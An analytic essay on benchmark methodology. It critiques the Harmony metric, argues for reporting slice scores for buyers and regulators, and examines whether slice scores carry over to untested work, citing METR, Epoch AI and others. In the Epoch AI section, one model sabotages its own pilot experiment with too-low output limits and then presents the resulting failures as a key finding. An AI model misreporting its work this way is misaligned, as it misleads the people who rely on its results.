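Suppose a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other. Its average of 70% describes neither half, so Harmony ought to be low, but it is 1, the maximum. Both halves lie 20 points from the average, so they have the same proximity. They are also the same size, so each has a share of one half, and two equal shares have the maximum entropy. Harmony would also be 1 if the scores were 100% and 0%.

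According to the current version of the paper, Harmony reaches 1 only when all the shares are equal. Any two slices of equal size meet that condition, whatever their scores. With more slices, Harmony depends on the pattern of scores but very little on how far apart they are. If the scores in the three-slice example were 68%, 70% and 72% instead of 50%, 70% and 90%, the differences would be a tenth as large. The bandwidth would shrink by the same factor, so Harmony would still be 0.98. The paper does say that the measure describes how performance is distributed and not the magnitude of the variation, but a reader deciding whether to trust an average mainly needs to know the magnitude.

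Harmony can also be too low when a model performs evenly. If a model had exactly the same score in all seven slices of ARC-Easy, its average would describe every slice perfectly. Every proximity would be 1, so the shares would equal the slice sizes, and because those sizes are unequal, Harmony would be only 0.89. The model would therefore rank below the one that scores 90% and 50%.

The same problem affects gains. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also apply the formula to changes in slice scores, to measure how evenly a larger model improves on a smaller one. They found that gains in the Qwen family became more even with size, although performance became less even. But splitting the invented benchmark by intent gives both of its upgrades a Harmony of 1, even though Upgrade A added 6 points to both bug fixing and explanation, while Upgrade B added 12 to bug fixing and nothing to explanation. Splitting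 by both intent and difficulty lowers B to 0.79, but a measure of broad improvement isn't safe to use alone if it can give a perfect score to an upgrade that had no effect on half the tasks.

Harmony values are also hard to compare between models because each model gets its own slices. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a benchmark may be representative for one model and not for another, and that human categories may be too coarse or missing. But a difference in Harmony can then come from the scores, the grouping, or both. Even within a model family, the question similarities measured for two models had an average correlation of only 0.58, and for StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark, it was 0.24. The researchers repeated the main analysis with one fixed grouping for all models and got similar results for the benchmarks. A fixed grouping also works for models whose internal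 probabilities are secret, so it seems the better choice for comparing models.

The case for reporting slice scores still holds, because they exposed the problem each time. Reports could also include the lowest slice score, or the range from lowest to highest, alongside the average. Both are simpler than Harmony, and for the model that scores 90% and 50%, either would reveal the problem that Harmony misses.

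### Choosing and regulating with a profile

A profile lets buyers apply their own weights. Suppose an online forum is choosing between GPT-4 1106 Preview and Mistral Large 2407 as a moderator, and 50 of every 1,000 posts are toxic. If its posts resemble ToxiGen's statements, GPT-4 would miss about 13 toxic posts and wrongly flag about 86 harmless ones. Mistral would miss about 6 and wrongly flag about 184. A forum for teenagers with paid staff to review complaints might well prefer Mistral, while a large site with no staff would probably want GPT-4. The models' shared average of 84.1% doesn't help with that choice. It is also a poor forecast of their accuracy on the forum, which would be about 90% for GPT-4 and 81% for Mistral.

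Buyers who already use a model have a different reason to want a profile. They have usually built prompts and checks around its strengths, so a loss in one slice can hurt them more than an equal gain elsewhere helps. They can compare the old and new profiles to see which parts of their own system to test before they switch.

Readers who want only one number can still calculate the average from a profile's slice scores and weights.

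Reporting results by slice helps regulators mainly by letting them set a minimum for each slice. In an average, successes on one kind of case can offset failures on another, which may be acceptable in a general ranking but unacceptable in a safety rule. All four models in the ToxiGen table would pass a rule that required 80% accuracy overall, but GPT-4 1106 Preview and Llama 3.1 70B would fail one that required 80% on toxic statements. Separate minimums also avoid the need to decide how much weight to give toxic statements relative to neutral ones, a decision that any average requires.

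The same approach can protect particular groups of people. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the most balanced of the models on ToxiGen, was 86.1% accurate overall but only 75% accurate on statements about Jewish people. The test has nearly 700 statements per group on average, so an 11-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the other models fell short by more than 10 points on the same group, so a regulator who compared only the models' averages would have missed a weakness that switching models wouldn't fix.

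## The case that a slice score shows little beyond its own tasks

A rule that requires 80% accuracy on ToxiGen's toxic statements protects a forum's users only if that accuracy carries over to what people post there. A sceptic about benchmarks would argue that the slice score is no evidence that it does, because forum posts differ from ToxiGen's statements in ways that nobody has measured. On this view, a profile of slice scores has the same weakness as an average, because both measure performance only on the test.

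### From a sample to a label

To put a task in a benchmark, somebody has to write it down, supply whatever a model needs to attempt it, and find a way to mark the answer, preferably by program so that evaluators can rerun the test on every new model. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho argues that this restricts benchmarks to "clean" and close-ended tasks, and compares it to searching under a streetlight.

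Tasks that take people days are scarce because paying people to do them for comparison is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run into this problem. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks then in its test suite that take people eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

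The sample then gets a label that covers much more work than its tasks do. In the invented programming benchmark, the slice called "hard bug fixing" has 100 bugs, each with a written report and a way to check the fix. People who fix hard bugs for a living also have to work out whether a complaint describes a bug, ask the customer what happened, and decide whether a repair is worth the risk of breaking something else. The label isn't dishonest, but most readers will assume it includes this other work.

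Getting from the sample to everything under the label takes evidence that the slice can't supply. Suppose that 40% of the work called "hard bug fixing" could be turned into test tasks, and that a model succeeds at 90% of that part. If u is its success rate on the other 60%, its success rate on the whole job is

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × u

If the test tasks cover 40% of a job and a model scores 90% on them, its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, because its success rate on the other 60% is unknown. Adding more test tasks from the same 40% makes the 90% more precise but leaves the range 60 points wide. Splitting those tasks into finer slices doesn't narrow the range, because every slice still comes from the same 40%. A 10-point rise on the test tasks adds 4 points to the success rate on the whole job, but the total change also depends on how much performance on the untested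 tasks rose or fell.

Some values of u are more likely than others, but we can only find reasons to prefer one by looking at the rest of the work.

Ho's example is GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts helped build. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the benchmark came out, but AI's effect on the economy stayed small. This only weakly supports the argument because firms are slow to adopt new tools, so the effect might have been small at first even if the models could do every job perfectly. Tests of the same models on both clean and messy work are more informative.

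### METR's update of November 2026

METR measures models' time horizons, usually at a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. In METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

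In its update, METR also tried to go beyond tasks that are easy to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two additions to the original suite: tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research.

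One of the judgment tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers scored. METR rates the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That is hard to reconcile with even a borderline rating above the bar, and METR's own wording is more reliable. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

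So the models whose time horizons grow tenfold a year are roughly passable at one kind of research judgment and below human level at another. These results support the sceptic's view that high ability on some tasks doesn't imply high ability on others. They give less support to the view that gains on some tasks don't come with gains on others, because the models also got better at evaluation design over the year. Two verbal ratings can't show whether they improved as fast at that as at coding, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

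Models are likely to do worse on the tasks that benchmarks leave out, because tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train on. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a program can check each attempt, and benchmark builders also want tasks that a program can check. In the example above, u is therefore probably well below 90%.

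Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It had not clearly sped up on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up may not extend to work harder to check.

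### Levels and rates of growth

Even a change in the kind of computer work can greatly change a model's time horizon. Ho cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's main suite would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on such tasks. In February, Ho asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site and Epoch AI's website, a task that takes Ho about two hours. One agent couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. Another copied the main text to the newsletter site but made up the footnotes.

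Those agents are now old, and the horizons for screen-based work were growing about as fast as the main ones, doubling roughly twice a year. At that pace, a 40- to 100-fold gap is a lag of about three years. A reader relying on a slice score from METR's suite would have badly misjudged what agents could do on a screen that month, but not how fast they were improving.

Growth rates don't always carry over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam's benchmark figures are estimates from Epoch AI's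 index, not METR's measurements.

METR's time horizons need careful interpretation even for software tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

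The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's suite is therefore a poor guide to how long a job someone can safely hand over to a model, though it is a good guide to how fast models are improving at tasks like its own.

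### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A more direct way to check a label is to give models the work itself and have people judge the result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools. The researchers marked the output against the rubric they would use for an employee's work, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

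A 65% rubric score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. The rubric items they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a table might well have passed this work. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, drew a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer drew a clean one. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

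In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six models, again marked by hand, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees on any task. The two newest models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Someone choosing between them by the index might have picked the model that scored 17 points lower on this work.

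The same study describes some of what the index misses. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, so asking a model to check itself wouldn't have fixed much. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not an employee.

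One research group's tasks can't represent office work in general, and its standard is strict. No model met that standard on any task, but this is partly because of how Epoch AI maintains the set. It had already removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch AI removes tasks once models master them, the remaining ones will always be tasks that models fail. The 17-point gap isn't affected, since both models faced the same tasks.

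Results on freelance work are similar across a wider range of trades. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of paid projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and web design. The score is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, the highest rate when the results were published. Many of these projects involve 3D models, drawings or sound, and a high score on a coding slice would have predicted that figure very poorly.

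### Training on one subject and testing on others

The sceptic's case would be much weaker if training on the testable part of a subject reliably improved the rest. Correlations between benchmarks can't establish this, as the example of the separate coding and mathematics teams showed. To test it, researchers have to train one model on a single subject and then evaluate it on others.

Huan and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 open-weights models tuned for reasoning, and found that for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and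 is rewarded for correct answers. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while the fine-tuned ones often lost general abilities. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and word choice far more than reinforcement learning did.

A 10-point gain in mathematics can accompany better or worse results elsewhere, depending on how the developer produced it, and a table of benchmark scores doesn't normally include that information. The result from Huan and colleagues is encouraging for current models to the extent that their developers rely on reinforcement learning, though the experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model from 2025, which is very different from the systems now at the top of the rankings. The other domains in the experiment were also benchmarks, so Huan and colleagues showed only that skill can spread from one set of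 testable tasks to another. The sceptic doubts that it spreads to tasks that nobody can easily test.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked for a similar spread in published results. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into seven types, such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. A model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type, but when a harder benchmark of that type appeared, scores often dropped. None of the three companies' models had reached 80% on 25 of the benchmarks, and 15 of those 25 had come out in 2025. Deveci and Ataman conclude that gains are often specific to individual benchmarks.

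The drops don't support that conclusion very well. People build new benchmarks to be hard, so first scores would be low even if the models' reasoning were completely general. Leaked questions could also have inflated the scores on the old benchmarks, as Deveci and Ataman note, but published scores can't separate the two explanations. The drops do show that a score of "90% in mathematics" means little without the name of the test.

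### Rankings and ruled-out claims

The evidence indicates that success on the tested work is related to success on the untested work, which the 36% to 96% range does not account for. Evaluation design improved while time horizons grew. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8%, and all three of the newly tested models beat every earlier one. Stronger supporting software for the agents contributed to that rise, but a prediction from benchmark scores that newer models would do better at freelance work would still have been right.

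*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* takes roughly this position. It argues that the order of models on a benchmark is fair evidence of their real order, but that the size of a gap doesn't mean much. If model A outscores model B on a coding test, A is probably better at coding, but we don't know by how much.

A small randomised trial supports the claim about order. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the Fable 5 group had better programmers. The trial is good evidence that the order carries over from models working alone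 to people working with them. But it was a pilot with a single task, and because a script's running time is as easy to measure as anything in a benchmark, the trial provides no evidence about work that is hard to mark.

Rankings are also least reliable where buyers most need them, between models with nearly the same score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, from October, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By subject, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Neither the index nor the subject scores gave reason to expect the two models to tie at 65% on Epoch AI's own work.

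The profile did rule out the claim that Astra was the stronger model at everything. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so the tests don't have to represent all of software engineering. It is enough that they are part of it and that Fable 5.1's lead on them is real.

A low slice score can rule out claims about a single model in the same way. Suppose the model in the bug-fixing example had scored 50% instead of 90% on the testable 40% of the work. Even if it succeeded at everything else, it would score only 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 = 80% on the whole job, so a seller who promised 95% would be wrong. A high score gives no comparable guarantee, because the model could still do badly on the untested 60%.

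A minimum score on toxic statements works best for ruling models out. If much of what a forum has to remove resembles ToxiGen's statements, its owner can reasonably reject GPT-4 1106 Preview for missing a quarter of them. Mistral Large 2407 passes, and the owner should next try it on a few hundred of the forum's own posts that human moderators have already judged.

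## Whether categories of intent and domain mark real differences

A forum owner who tests a model on toxic posts assumes that spotting them is a distinct skill, so a model can be better or worse at it than its general ability suggests. Anyone who reports separate scores for categories such as "law" or "asking for advice" makes the same assumption about those categories, and it can be false. For example, an evaluator could group a benchmark's questions by their first letter and report a score for each group, but those scores would not be a good basis for choosing a model.

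If a category marks a real difference, models' results should correlate more within it than across its border, including on new tasks. Suppose ten models take two separate sets of law questions and two of biology questions. If the two law sets correlate at 0.9, and so do the two biology sets, but law and biology correlate at only 0.7, then a model's law result predicts its performance on other law questions better than its biology result does. If every correlation is 0.9, the labels group the questions by subject but don't identify separate abilities. Epoch AI's median rank correlations pass this test by a modest margin, at 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them.

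A difference in average scores is not enough to show that two categories mark a real difference. If every model scores 20 points lower on law than on biology, the law questions may just be harder, and the models could rank identically on both.

### Categories that experts choose

Most benchmark builders choose their categories first and then collect tasks to fill them. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, starts from jobs, and covers 44 occupations in nine major industries, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Starting from jobs keeps builders from picking only the fields where AI does well. But occupations reflect how employers divide up work, and the abilities a model needs may not divide the same way. For example, an accountant and a lawyer might both ask a model to find an inconsistency in a long document.

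Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from occupations or shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the best models profitably, so they test 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and exclude government, real estate and insurance. They also argue that GDPval's tasks are out of date because OpenAI designed them before AI agents were common.

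The two benchmarks differ mainly in their weights. GDPx gives insurance a weight of zero, which suits an investor who agrees with its revenue forecast but doesn't suit an insurer. A gain in all 11 GDPx domains would be broad only across those domains.

GDPx gives some evidence that its domains differ. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in AI research and materials science, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering. Models from the same developer were sometimes strongest in similar domains, which would be unlikely if these strengths were all due to chance. However, the best overall score was only 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those two domains can't separate the models.

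Some of the other differences come from safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, rather than from ability. Kan and colleagues warn that these classifiers lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They think Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology probably comes from weaker classifiers. That lead still matters to a company that needs a model for biology, since blocked requests are no use to it, but a researcher who wants to know which model understands biology best has reason to ignore it.

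Even when experts define the categories, some tests could fit more than one. Artificial Analysis puts Terminal-Bench 4.0 under coding but Terminal-Bench-Science under science, and it puts its medical tests under science instead of knowledge work. Correlations between models' scores could settle such cases. If models' scores on Terminal-Bench-Science correlate more strongly with their coding scores than with their physics scores, the test belongs with coding.

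### Categories that come from users

Users think about what they want done, and one request can draw on several abilities. Planning a trip, for example, may take knowledge, reasoning and a web search. For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 712 people in 23 countries for five to ten requests they had made to a chatbot, and for the purpose of each. The dataset, User Reported Scenarios, has 1,846 requests: 573 for facts, 528 for solving professional problems, 269 for advice, 193 for creative ideas, 159 for leisure and 124 for help with a text.

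Participants could write in a purpose beyond the six listed, but none proposed a valid one. This only weakly supports the list, because people filling in a form tend to tick the closest box. Earlier studies divided similar requests into five intents for Bing and nine for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues' examples also show that the categories overlap. One person filed a request to explain photosynthesis to a nine-year-old under creativity, and another filed a question about the shelf life of baked croissants under advice, though either could have gone under facts.

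Wang and colleagues then ran ten models on 1,024 of the requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4o scored highest for five of the six intents, and Qwen-max scored highest for the sixth, help with a text, with 8.24 to GPT-4o's 7.86.

The published scores are enough for half of the correlation test. Across the ten models, scores for facts, problems, advice, creativity and leisure correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.96, while text help correlates with these five at 0.72 to 0.86. On this evidence, the five look like nearly the same ability, and text help looks slightly different. Chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference, since text help had 82 requests, about as many as leisure or creativity. The rest of the test would require splitting each intent's requests into two groups and correlating the scores between them. With ten models and a single judge, it is only a reasonable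 guess that text help is distinct.

The benchmark's average scores for the six intents correlated at 0.95 with the satisfaction that 420 participants reported, and both were lower for advice, creativity and leisure. This is good evidence that the chatbots of early 2024 served those three purposes less well, but it isn't evidence that the purposes need different abilities, because all ten models could share the same weaknesses.

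Benchmark builders also use the word "intention" loosely. *RMTBench* (2025), a role-playing benchmark in English and Chinese, says it groups its scenarios by user intention. But two of its five groups, understanding a character and staying in character, describe what the model has to do rather than what the user wants.

Usage records are much larger than any survey. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use sorted messages by broad purpose into asking, doing and expressing. Epoch AI has built a ChatGPT Usage explorer on metadata from 8.3 million messages, as Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Such records are the best source for weighting categories because they show how often people make each kind of request, but they don't show whether different kinds need different abilities from a model. "Doing" would include both fixing a bug and drafting a letter, and a model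 could easily improve at one and not the other.

### Categories found in the tasks

A researcher can have a program find categories instead of choosing them by hand. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of abilities this way. A language model first writes a short description of the ability that each task requires, and a second model turns each description into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then groups tasks with similar embeddings and keeps splitting the groups until it reaches single tasks. Finally, a language model names every group by summarising the groups below it.

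Unlike Harmony's clusters, the tree doesn't depend on the model under test, so any number of models can share it. To find one model's weaknesses, the program starts at the top and checks at each group whether accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups fall below the threshold too, so it doesn't report "algebra" as a weakness when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of geometry problems that needed trigonometry.

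The weaknesses carried over to new tasks, where accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold. Zeng and colleagues found the weaknesses on one part of a benchmark and checked them on the rest. They also checked weaknesses found on MATH against a separate set of college mathematics problems. But a group of problems could pass this check just because it is hard for every model, as trigonometric geometry may be, without testing a separate ability.

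Zeng and colleagues came closer to an answer by generating extra training problems for a small Llama model, aimed either at its weak groups or at mathematics in general. The targeted problems raised its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as the general ones. They also raised it more than problems aimed at weaknesses that two rival methods had found, so the particular groups seem to matter. But targeting several topics may have helped just by making the problems more varied. Training on problems from the same number of randomly chosen groups would have tested this.

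One of the groups they found measured what voters liked rather than an ability. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 in a group about inclusive and ethical communication. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters often preferred a toxic answer to a refusal.

In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o solve 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill behind each step, at several levels of detail. A skill-slice is all the questions, from any benchmark, that share a skill. After merging near-duplicates, they had 332 slices with at least 100 questions each.

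GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4% of one another in overall accuracy, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. When each of the three model families was upgraded, some skills improved more than twice as much as the average and others did not improve at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus by nearly 50% on many legal skills. With several hundred subsets of questions to compare, the most extreme differences will always look large partly by chance.

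Moayeri and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that these skills carry over. The weaker one is that each model's accuracies by skill on MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark, correlated at 0.79 or more with its accuracies on the same skills in benchmarks with images. If some skills are hard for all models in both kinds of benchmark, this correlation would be high even if every model had the same strengths and weaknesses.

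The better evidence comes from sending each question to whichever of the three models had done best on all the other questions that needed the same skills. That raised accuracy by about 3 points over using any one model. If the models had the same strengths, or differed only by chance, choosing between them would not raise accuracy. Some of the gain may come from models being good at particular benchmarks, because the other questions included ones from the same benchmark. The models' strengths do seem to differ, but the small gain suggests that the differences are much smaller overall than the gaps of nearly 20 points in the most extreme slices.

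### How researchers check the labels

The reliability of a slice depends on the accuracy of its labels. Random labelling errors make slices look more alike. Suppose a model scores 80% on true law questions and 60% on true biology questions, and the labeller puts 13% of each in the wrong set. If the sets are the same size, the "law" slice scores 0.87 × 80 + 0.13 × 60 = 77.4% and the "biology" slice scores 62.6%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 14.8. BenchHub's labeller gets about 13% of subjects wrong, though it chooses from many more than two. Errors that aren't random can be worse, because they can create a gap. If a labeller tends to call any difficult question "reasoning", models will look bad at reasoning.

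Researchers usually check labels by comparing two labellers, but the percentage of matches can flatter them. If two people each put 90% of requests under "problem solving" at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example, 90% agreement gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44.

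Moayeri and colleagues dealt with the problem by mixing each question's skills with an equal number of decoys, which were randomly drawn skills that didn't apply. This would expose a checker that approved everything. Three other language models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant and rarely accepted a decoy. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people judged 95.7% relevant and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time. The labels were about as good on questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which matters because hard questions are the most useful to break down by skill.

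Even when a skill is relevant to a question, it may not determine whether a model answers correctly. Each question has about 15 skill labels, and a model that fails a chemistry question may understand molar mass but make an arithmetic error. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single solution steps into short questions and asked each model every question five times. Models contradicted themselves more on skills where their slice scores were low; the correlation between contradiction rate and accuracy was −0.675. Slice scores therefore reflect the named skill, but other factors also affect them.

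### When properties travel together

Even when tasks are labelled perfectly, comparing two slices can mislead if their tasks differ in more than the label. In *MTVA-Bench*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models as telephone agents in 490 simulated calls in seven languages. One small model, phonellm, scored 52.9 in English and 22.4 in Marathi. The researchers do not conclude that the model is worse at Marathi, because each language has different agents and tasks, and the Marathi calls could be harder. They say that isolating the effect of language would require translating the same calls and checking that the versions are equivalent.

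Comparing two models on the same calls partly avoids this problem. The leading model, gpt-5.6-sol, beat qwen3.8-27b by 17 points in English and 19 in Spanish, but by 21 to 31 points in the five Indian languages. If the Indian-language calls were simply harder for every model, we would have no particular reason to expect a wider gap. Mishra and colleagues also saw a likely cause. In 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, qwen3.8-27b wrote mostly in Latin letters, which a Hindi speech system can't read aloud properly. The tasks could still have contributed if the Indian-language calls involved other things that qwen3.8-27b does badly.

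MTVA-Bench's clearest split is between completing the caller's task and conducting the conversation, because every call gets a score for both. Three of the seven models were within half a point of each other on tasks but 18 points apart on conversation. The calls were nearly all the same, so the tasks can't explain that spread, but a habit of one of the three models can. That model, gpt-5.2, said nothing to the caller during 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls. A developer might be able to fix that with one line of instructions, so a category can mark a difference between models that is real but shallow.

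User Reported Scenarios has a similar problem with language. In the full dataset, two-thirds of the requests to solve a professional problem are in Chinese, compared with about a third of the requests for facts. A model that is unusually good at Chinese would therefore look unusually good at solving problems.

A gap between categories that appears for every model can still come from the particular tasks chosen for each category. *OCTAVE* (2026), which tests models on building browser games, found higher pass rates for mobile games than for desktop games in all 11 combinations of model and supporting software and in all eight capabilities it measured. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap, but the mobile and desktop games are separate sets of tasks, so the mobile games may just have been easier.

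A new version of a benchmark can also change several things at once. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added categories such as security patches and performance optimisation, to match the real distribution of coding work more closely. It also made the marking stricter and the tasks larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% between the versions, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and went from third to last among the six models compared. SWE-2 may be bad at security patches, at large changes or at satisfying strict reviewers, but we can't tell which from the two totals.

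### Crossing categories with difficulty

Difficulty is the property most likely to differ between categories. The invented programming benchmark avoided this problem by having 100 tasks for each combination of intent and difficulty. Suppose its builders had instead collected 160 easy and 40 hard bug-fixing tasks, but 40 easy and 160 hard explanation tasks. The current model solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones for both intents, so it would score 72% on bug fixing and 48% on explanation. The 24-point gap would look like a weakness in explaining code, but it would come entirely from the different mix of easy and hard tasks.

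In a crossed design, every intent or domain appears at every level of difficulty, preferably in equal numbers, so that readers can compare categories at the same difficulty. *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools* (2024) shows how to report these combinations with little extra work. It attaches metadata to each test case, runs every case once, and then regroups the results by type of code, by difficulty or by both. This only helps with properties recorded in the metadata. Although MTVA-Bench has 245 medium and 245 hard calls, its language slices are still hard to interpret.

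Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, combined problem type with difficulty for 584 problems from programming contests. Former olympiad medallists labelled the types, and a blind review settled their disagreements. Each problem also has a difficulty rating from human contests, and the three tiers are bands of that rating. The ratings use the same kind of logistic curve as item response theory. A contestant rated R solves a problem of difficulty D with probability

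P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

Some types of problem are much harder than others. Problems on segment trees, a way of storing data for fast searches, have an average difficulty of 2629, while "ad hoc" problems, which fit no standard method, average 1578. A model rated 2400 on segment trees and 1500 on ad hoc problems would solve 21% of segment tree problems and 39% of ad hoc problems if each were of average difficulty for its type. Its raw scores would therefore make it look weaker on segment trees, even though its rating there is 900 points higher.

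To account for difficulty, Zheng and colleagues calculated a separate rating for each type of problem. Models did well on problems where knowledge of standard techniques or patient derivation helps. Most were rated below 1500 on game theory, ad hoc and other problems that depend on a single insight. Human contestants' ratings varied less across types. Problems have about two and a half type labels on average, so the ratings aren't fully independent.

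This is good evidence that the types mark a difference between models and people. It is weaker evidence of differences among models, because the models mostly had the same weaknesses. If every model's score drops by the same amount on insight problems, a buyer can learn from those results to be careful with such problems, but not which model to choose.

The scores are out of date. In June 2025 the best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of easy problems, 54% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, for an overall rating of 2116. Codesota's leaderboard page, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, now lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. By the formula above, that increase raises the chance of solving a problem rated 3000, the bottom of the hard tier, from under 1% to 34%. An overall rating doesn't show whether performance on the weak problem types has caught up with the rest.

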